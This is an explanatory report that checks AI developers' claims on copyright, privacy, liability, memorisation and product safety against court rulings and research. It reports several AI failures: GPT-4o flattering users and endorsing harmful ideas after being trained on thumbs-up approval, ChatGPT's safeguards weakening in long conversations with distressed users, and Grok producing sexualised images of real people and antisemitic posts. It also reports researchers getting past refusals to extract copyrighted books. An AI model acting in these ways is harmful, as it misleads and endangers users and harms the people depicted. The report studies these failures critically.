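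Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on 4 November 2025 that an article can be intangible, so Stability lost that point. But she also held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. Training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's weights, but she found that the weights had never stored the pictures' visual information, only patterns and features learned from them, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025). Getty won a small trade mark claim because early versions of the model produced a few images with something like its watermark, according to Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment*.

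Stability's general counsel said afterwards that the ruling "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue", but the core issue was training, which the court had not decided. In December 2025 Smith had wording added to the court's order to make this clear and to state that Getty had withdrawn that part of the case, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She also allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in the week that Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), and Hogan Lovells list it as pending.

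### Does a model contain copies?

The Munich court found copies in a set of weights and the London court found none, but much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges ChatGPT reciting its members' lyrics. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) notes in a side-by-side summary that there was no evidence of a memorised picture in London. Had Getty shown Stable Diffusion reproducing particular photographs on request, Smith would have faced a much harder question. Without the recited lyrics, GEMA could hardly have proved that the models contained them.

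The legal questions also differed. The Munich court applied the EU's broad right over reproduction in any form, so it only had to decide whether the lyrics could be recovered from the weights. Smith had to interpret "infringing copy" in a British statute, and the decisive question was whether the weights had ever held a copy. An English judge given GEMA's evidence might still refuse to call the weights a copy, on the view that a model can compute a text without containing it, and neither judgment settles that question.

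Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a work only if the work is easy to extract. Both European rulings could be right under that test. The same model could also contain one song but not another, so OpenAI's statement that its models do not store texts would be too broad, as would a claim that they store everything they were trained on. Lemley has represented developers, including Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, though he and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy.

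### Like Company v. Google

Germany's courts, unlike Britain's, have to follow the EU Court of Justice, which has its first case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini (earlier called Bard). REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes one exchange in the case, in which a user asked for a summary of an article about a singer's plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton and got a detailed one. Like Company says that Google trained on its articles and reproduced them in answers. Google denies infringing the publisher's rights and maintains that exceptions, including the one for text and data mining, would cover any copying.

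The Hungarian court referred questions about both training and answers. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the EU Court would have to decide whether the mining exception covers generative AI, and "with it the fate of advanced AI training in the EU". The Court may not decide this, because on 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they decline to answer the training questions. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the special right that EU law gives press publishers covers only online use, which does not include training.

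Szpunar still addressed training, and said the mining exception generally allows it. This view helps developers and is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's narrower reading. He was more critical of a chatbot that fetches articles from the web and uses them to compose an answer. The Court's press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), says it matters whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall. It also matters whether the answer only relates facts, which nobody owns, or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The company running the chatbot is liable if such use is inherent in its business model, or if the company has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

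*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) is bad for Google on answers and good for it on training, but the headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot* (2026) reported only the bad part. The Wikimedia Foundation drew roughly the same distinction in the New York case against OpenAI. Szpunar describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional, however. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to, and they had only begun their deliberations in November, so there is no ruling yet against which to check Google's claim.

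### OpenAI and Italian privacy law

OpenAI's claim to comply with European privacy law has been in dispute since March 2023, when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Twitter that it would withdraw ChatGPT from Italy, "though we think we are following all privacy laws". OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after making changes the Garante had demanded.

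The investigation continued. It had started with press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had used people's personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing them. The regulator also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to it and for failing to check users' ages, and ordered the company to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

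The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the trial court in Rome, suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 because the case belonged to the Irish regulator. EU privacy law gives a company with a European base one lead regulator, in the country of that base, and OpenAI had put an Irish subsidiary in charge of its European service in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The judge therefore did not consider OpenAI's other objections. These reasons, which became available in May 2026, contradict Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which said the day after the annulment that the ruling "overturns the substance of the authority's decision". PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) is right that OpenAI won completely, but, as a later PPC Land article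 put it, the court "never examined whether OpenAI had actually complied" with the law.

Altman's claim is therefore unresolved. The Garante's findings no longer have legal force, but nobody has refuted them. The Garante could challenge the judgment only on points of law, at Italy's Court of Cassation. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* notes that Irish scrutiny of OpenAI continues. Cross-Border Data Forum counted the Garante's decision as the only final enforcement decision in Europe over generative AI under the EU's privacy law. A developer could therefore truthfully say in 2026 that no such fine had survived, but that would be very weak evidence that developers comply with the law.

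### Liability for what chatbots write

Two American cases tested whether a developer is liable for harm caused by a chatbot's statements. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the suit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. OpenAI argued that it had warned users about such errors, was not at fault, and had not harmed Walters.

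Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, on several grounds, each sufficient. She found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings and had said that it could not open the document. The journalist also checked the story and soon found that it was false. Cason found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. He argued that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent in itself, but Cason thought this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. Walters also admitted that he had lost nothing.

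OpenAI's defence succeeded, but the facts were unusually favourable to the company. A plaintiff whose employer had believed a similar falsehood and fired him would have a much stronger case. The ruling also binds no other court. It gives developers a legal reason to warn that their products make mistakes, so such warnings are not purely admissions against their own interest.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented personalities. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Garcia sued the service's developer and Google in a federal court in Florida. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbot wrote. It compared the conversations to films and video games,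 for which American courts have refused to hold publishers liable after a suicide. It also relied on its users' right to receive speech.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She accepted that Character Technologies could raise its users' free speech rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression. This was not a final ruling, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product with a defective design. A manufacturer can be liable for such a defect even if it was not careless. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, leaving the free speech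 claim unresolved.

### Counting the results

| Case | Developer's claim | Result for the developer | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA* | GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not store specific texts | loss, under appeal | contradicted for nine songs, by one trial court |
| *Getty* | Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy | mixed: won on copyright, lost a small trade mark claim; under appeal | borne out, by one trial judge |
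| *Like Company* | Gemini does not infringe press publishers' rights | no ruling | unresolved |
| Italian fine | OpenAI follows privacy law | win, on jurisdiction | unresolved |
| *Walters* | OpenAI is not liable for ChatGPT's false statement | win | borne out, by one trial judge |
| *Garcia* | Chatbot output is protected speech | early setback, then settlement | unresolved |

The six claims led to two wins for developers, one loss, one mixed result and two cases without a final ruling. Courts answered only three of the claims, two of them in the developer's favour. If courts agreed with developers half the time, developers would have a 50% chance of winning at least two of three claims. If courts agreed with them only 30% of the time, the chance would still be about one in five. The count is therefore too small to show whether developers are usually right or usually wrong about the law.

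The six cases are not a fair sample either, because they are famous and three of them involve OpenAI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World also lists a Hamburg decision that the mining exception covered a non-profit group's training dataset, and a Hangzhou decision that allows training if the model does not produce infringing output. Settlements and withdrawals skew the sample further, because they remove the claims that one side most feared losing, such as Getty's claim about training. The law also differs from case to case, so a defamation win in Georgia is almost no guide to privacy cases in Italy. If the Court of Appeal in London reverses Smith on the meaning of "infringing copy", the tally will fall from two out of three to one out of three.

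## Claims about training data and what models store

Whether a model contains copies of its training data is partly a question of fact, and the developer is best placed to answer it because it has both the data and the weights. Outsiders usually have to infer what a model has stored from what it writes. They have still shown that some models store whole books, which contradicts what several developers told the US government in 2023. The developers' claim that ordinary users seldom see copied text was better supported.

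### What the developers said

In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on AI and copyright. Google replied that a model contains "no copy of the training data", according to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. OpenAI wrote that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and consist of "large strings of numbers", according to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Meta also denied that models store copyrighted data, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. Stability AI said that "Models learn behaviors, they do not store works", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Here's Why AI Companies Think They Can Use Photographers' Work Without Compensation* (2023).

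OpenAI and Meta also made statements to the Copyright Office that were hard to reconcile with these denials. OpenAI conceded in its reply comments that a model can "on rare occasions" memorise text and repeat it word for word, which it called "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study as finding a memorisation rate of about one per cent in one model. The Copyright Office noted that the study had found a rate of *at least* one per cent, in a model trained on more than 200 million documents, so the amount of memorised text "may not be trivial".

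After The New York Times sued, OpenAI (2024) called verbatim output a "rare bug" and memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process". It added that the Times seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by pasting long excerpts from its own articles. A few examples of copied text cannot refute the claim that copying is rare, although one memorised book is enough to refute a claim that models store no copies.

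### How memorisation arises and how to measure it

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next word more likely, and nothing in this procedure restricts the model to learning general patterns. A model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the data, and larger models memorise more. The Copyright Office gives the example of the linguist Noam Chomsky's deliberately meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, Meta's Llama 3 had a 20% chance of continuing with "green", and then more than a 90% chance of producing each of the other three words. The chance of completing the whole sentence was therefore at least 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 15%, whereas a model that had never seen the sentence would hardly ever produce it.

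The standard test does the same with longer passages. Researchers take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book, give the model the first 50, called the prefix, and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance, the probability p of producing the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 200 tries (0.5%). If each token had a 50% chance, p would be about one in a quadrillion. A probability of 0.5% is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, even though most people who typed in the same prefix would get something else. Few people would type in the prefix at all. If one prompt in a million contained it, the passage would appear about once in 200 million prompts.

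Google and Meta have used this test in reports on their own models, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta used to train Llama. They chose half the books at random and half by hand, including works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps and counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of completing it.

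To check that a good model could not reach this threshold by guessing, the researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could complete only widely reprinted quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

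Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that it would complete correctly at least half the time made up about 43% of the Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words, it reproduced the whole 300-page book almost verbatim. Meta's one per cent was also an average, and a model can have a low average even if it has memorised entire books.

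Meta's denial was already wrong when the company made it in October 2023. Meta had released its first Llama models that February, and Cooper and colleagues found that a large model from that release could complete passages covering 25% of the Harry Potter book with a probability of at least 1%. The figure was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, so newer models had memorised more of the book. One of the researchers, Mark Lemley, has represented Meta in court, which makes bias against the company less likely.

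The results also count against some authors' claim that models store copies of everything. No model tested could complete passages covering more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because memorisation has to be established separately for each book and model.

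### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its answers. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these safeguards worked in four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

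| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Did researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | no |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | no |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | yes |

Harry Potter was an extreme case. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers recovered nothing from any model for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, or for a novel published in July 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. They mostly reported the best run for each model and book, and used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking of the companies' safeguards.

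GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. This fits OpenAI's statement that it has measures to prevent verbatim output, but it does not show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights. The researchers notified all four companies of their results in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. Three months later, the method still worked on some of the systems.

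OpenAI and Google sell a service that lets customers train the companies' models further, and Liu and colleagues studied the effects of such training. Before any extra training, GPT-4o reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from 81 copyrighted books. After the researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, the models reproduced passages of up to 460 words from books that were not in the extra training data. Liu and colleagues reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

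Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that Liu and colleagues' headline result is invalid. Cooper worked on both of the earlier book studies and accepts that models memorise, but objects that Liu and colleagues counted every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Five words in a row can easily match by chance, and the plot summaries also gave the models many of the right words in the right order. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4o on artificial stories, it still scored 19% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they treated as showing very little extraction.

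Liu and colleagues' figures for match length support the objection. In their tests on authors other than the one used for the extra training, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Cooper accepts that the passages of hundreds of words are genuine. Those passages show that GPT-4o had memorised text that it did not normally output, but the 85–90% figure does not measure how much of a book a customer could get. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in current or planned lawsuits wanted to cite the paper as evidence.

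### How often ordinary users see copied text

Ahmed and colleagues spent about $120 recovering the Harry Potter novel from Claude, and few people would go to this much trouble for a book they could buy. In the New York case, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats. At that rate a single user would rarely get one, but a company of OpenAI's size would produce them regularly, at about 1,200 per billion chats. The count comes from a party to the lawsuit, but an outside test also gives OpenAI some support. In January 2024 ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI lawsuits, tried the Times's technique and could not repeat its results. The blogger suspected that OpenAI had at least partly fixed the problem.

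Shorter overlaps are common. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compares several models' answers to ordinary requests with text on the internet. The share of text that matched word for word ranged from about 7% for Gemini to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus, and it was higher for encyclopedia-style articles than for creative writing. Long copied passages were rare, and some of the short ones may be stock phrases.

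How often models copy text also depends on what users ask for. The Munich court found that simple questions were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce well-known song lyrics. Google evidently expects such requests, because Gemini has a filter that blocks some answers and labels them "RECITATION". Liu and colleagues triggered it with *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and several other bestsellers. The filter is sensible, but Google's need for it makes it hard to keep claiming that its models contain no copies.

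Calling memorisation a "bug" is also only partly right. Developers try to prevent long verbatim output, but some memorisation is useful because people expect a chatbot to know famous quotations. The Copyright Office cites the view that models work best when they memorise neither too little nor too much.

### Do the weights contain the book?

OpenAI is right that a model's weights are numbers, and nobody can open the file and read a novel in it. The economist Tyler Cowen went further, joking that with the right rules for measuring and translating, one could find the day's lead Times article on a toothpick. In this view, the copying comes from the prompt, and a user who extracts an article has in effect supplied it.

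Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reply that copying happens during training, and that verbatim output only reveals it. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of it from the model, exactly or nearly so. The experiments support their view. The rules for reading an article off a toothpick would have to contain about as much information as the article, whereas Llama 3.1 70B produced 300 pages from only a few words. Prompts also failed to reproduce novels published after the models were trained, which they should have been able to do if the prompts did the copying. Few people would deny that an MP3 file contains a song, though it is also just a string of numbers.

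The comparison with an MP3 holds only for works that a model has memorised. It also doesn't settle the legal question, which courts in Munich and London have answered differently. According to the Copyright Office, whether the weights infringe depends on whether the model "has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Training Raises Tricky Analysis, Copyright Office Report Says*, 2025). That test requires evidence about particular works, so a developer cannot pass it just by explaining that its models learn patterns.

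### "Publicly available" data

Developers often describe their training data as "publicly available". The Copyright Office cites comments by Anthropic and OpenAI when it discusses the phrase, and cautions that it does not mean "authorized" and may mean only that the data were somewhere on the internet. That meaning would cover both a Wikipedia article, which anyone may copy under a licence, and the 196,640 books in Books3, which came from an unauthorised file-sharing site. Most readers would take the phrase to mean material that its owner chose to make public.

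Lawsuits revealed what the phrase "publicly available" left out, including Anthropic's seven million pirated copies of books and Meta's use of pirate libraries. In a March 2025 motion quoted by the Copyright Office, Meta said it had removed copyright information and other repetitive text from its training data, and described this as standard practice to improve performance. Two judges disagreed about how much the piracy mattered to fair use, but neither could have considered it from the phrase "publicly available" alone.

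OpenAI's wording was more careful in a January 2024 post. OpenAI said that training on "publicly available internet materials" is fair use, which does not imply that it trained only on such materials, and the post also mentioned partnerships to obtain material that was not public. A lawyer for the Times, quoted by Fortune (2024), pointed to another part of the post, saying that it "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work".

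A model's output is weak evidence of where its developer got a book. Liu and colleagues found that 80 of their 81 test books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate collection, and inferred that some leading developers had probably trained on pirated copies. But those collections are so large that they would contain most well-known books whether or not OpenAI had used them. The researchers also searched two large collections of web pages for the longest passages the models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, which suggests that the models had learned from complete books. But when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Even a passage that appears nowhere on the web could have come from a book the developer had bought and scanned, so only the developer's records can show where it got a copy.

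### False, misleading or incomplete

| Claim | Developer | Verdict | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models contain "no copy of the training data" | Google, 2023 | contradicted | false as a general statement |
| Models "do not store copies" of what they learn from | OpenAI, 2023 | contradicted | false for some works |
| Models do not store copyrighted data | Meta, October 2023 | contradicted | false of a model Meta had already released |
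| One model memorised about one per cent of its data | Meta, 2023 | partly borne out | misleading, because the average hides whole books |
| Models are "large strings of numbers" | OpenAI, 2023 | borne out | true but incomplete |
| Verbatim output is a "rare bug" | OpenAI, January 2024 | partly borne out | true of most chats, less so of famous texts |
| Training data are "publicly available" | Anthropic, 2023 | partly borne out | literally true, but misleading about pirated books |
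| Training uses "publicly available internet materials" | OpenAI, January 2024 | unresolved | incomplete, and model output cannot show how OpenAI got its books |

Google and OpenAI made their denials to a copyright agency that wanted to know whether protected works survive in the model. An ordinary reader would have understood the denials to mean that nobody could get the text back out, although the companies could argue that a "copy" means a file that someone can open and read. By November 2023, researchers had extracted text from ChatGPT, including one verbatim passage of more than 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

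Stability AI's similar statement has fared better so far. A judge in London accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store pictures, though she had no evidence that the model had memorised any.

Meta has the weakest excuse because it had evidence against its own denial when it wrote to the Copyright Office. The study it cited for the one per cent figure was about how much language models memorise.

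## Assurances that a released product is safe

An assurance that a product is safe covers everything that hundreds of millions of people might do with it, so a developer can test only a tiny sample of those uses. Developers rarely call a product safe outright. More often they say that they have tested it, added safeguards or fixed a fault. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, have both made such statements and then faced evidence of serious failures. Some of these failures would have been very hard to find before release, but others were so common that nine reporters found them in a few days.

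### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one of the worse examples, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied slogans celebrating hunger.

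OpenAI had not announced the update, so there is no launch-day assurance to check. The closest thing to one was its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". But the Model Spec sets out goals, so a model's failure to meet them does not make the document false.

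OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more useful because it describes the evidence staff had before the release. They ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, a step they call a "vibe check". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

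OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good and trial users liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers released the new version because of the test results and user feedback, despite the expert testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

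The user trial was a poor tie-breaker because users' approval had probably helped cause the fault. In training, OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People often like to be told they are right, so a model trained partly to win approval was likely to do well in a trial that measured approval.

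By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and the programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second to a good engineering post-mortem. The second account is also easy to believe, because OpenAI admitted overriding its own testers, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The company promised that testers' doubts could block future launches even when user trials looked good.

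### ChatGPT and users in distress

Sycophancy is most dangerous when the user is mentally unwell. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued the company. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, they allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. Those mentions could include advice to call a suicide hotline, so the count alone doesn't show what ChatGPT told him.

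OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). It said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. It said it had also trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help, and that its filters automatically blocked answers that went against this training. But OpenAI admitted that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that the filters had let through some content they should have blocked.

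Most of these assurances are about what ChatGPT "is trained to" do, so they can be true even if it often fails to do it. The claim about automatic blocking is more definite, and OpenAI's own admission shows that it was only partly accurate. The admission about long conversations went against the company's interest, because it was facing a lawsuit over ChatGPT's months of conversations with one teenager. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" of the weakness but did not say how long it had known.

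Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people.

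OpenAI retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that in everyday use the new version gave 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. It also tested the new version on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, where 91% of answers met the standards, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. On a similar test about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the share meeting the standards rose from 27% to 92%.

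The 27% is the most revealing of these figures. OpenAI's August post said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. That may well have been true, and the October test used cases chosen because models tend to fail them. But few readers of the August post would have guessed that GPT-5 would fall short in nearly three-quarters of such cases.

OpenAI also did not publish the rate of poor answers in everyday use, only how much it had fallen. A 65% reduction leaves 35 failures for every 100 before, but without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how common failures still are. The standard for a poor answer is also debatable, because clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

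A later OpenAI post raises doubts about the claimed fix for long conversations. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were "over 95%" reliable in them. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that another update had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it must have started at 67% or less, well below the 95% estimate.

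The results probably differed because the two tests measured different things. The October test used long conversations in which the user asked for instructions for self-harm. The May test used conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually, so that earlier messages changed the meaning of a harmless-looking request. The 95% figure may have been accurate for the first kind of conversation, but it was weak evidence about the second.

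All these numbers come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without its users' conversations and its grading rules. The main outside evidence so far is lawsuits. By February 2026 a court had combined several mental health cases against OpenAI into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were planning more. In June a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleged that it had deepened his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim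 that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing a woman's anti-seizure medication before she died.

These are allegations, and OpenAI points out that first filings often leave out important facts. Even if all are true, they can't show how often ChatGPT fails or whether the updates helped. People sue months or years after the event, so a lawsuit filed in late 2026 may concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's claim to have made ChatGPT safer for people in distress is plausible but unresolved.

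### Grok's posts and images

In July 2025 the @grok account, which answers users publicly on X, posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed faulty code around the model for making Grok echo extremist posts by users. It said it had removed the code and redesigned the system to prevent a repeat. The European Commission sent X questions about the posts that September, according to IT-Online. The assurance is unresolved because outsiders can't inspect the code, and a few harmless answers would not prove that users could no longer provoke similar posts.

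The evidence about Grok's images is much better. The fullest chronology is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23–24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

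xAI had considered this danger before the launch. Its privacy assessment mentioned that someone might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation, but it rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. It did not consider that large numbers of people might do this at once. Nor did xAI assess the @grok account separately, on the grounds that the account only gave people another way to use existing features. The Canadian regulator disagreed, because @grok posts its images where anyone in the thread can see them.

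xAI and X then announced a series of fixes, and journalists, campaigners and regulators checked them:

| Date in 2026 | Assurance | What the checks found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can generate and edit images | The limit applied to @grok, and free accounts still worked elsewhere in March | partly borne out |
| 14 January | Technical measures stop the Grok account putting real people in revealing clothing | @grok improved, but people could still make such images and post them on X | partly borne out |
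| 6 March | Grok does not permit intimate images of real people without their consent | A Dutch foundation made one three days later | contradicted |
| March | The measures cut X's "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half | X did not make clear what total had halved | unresolved |

The first announcement (quoted in Fortune, 2026) did not mention that the limit covered only one way of reaching Grok. In the second, which was more carefully worded, X said it had acted to prevent "the Grok account" from making such edits (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This was partly true. AI Forensics, another non-profit, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled around the end of December, but in only about 10% by 13–14 January.

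Reuters then tested the separate Grok chatbot. Nine reporters gave it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked it to show them in sexualised or humiliating poses. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, including 17 in which a reporter had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Some of these requests may have come before the fix took full effect, but Grok still complied with 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Yet xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had extended its new protections to the chatbot on 14 January.

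xAI and X blamed "adversarial users" who had slipped past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". That may explain some of the images made in December. It does not explain the Reuters results, because the reporters asked openly and often told Grok that the subject had not agreed.

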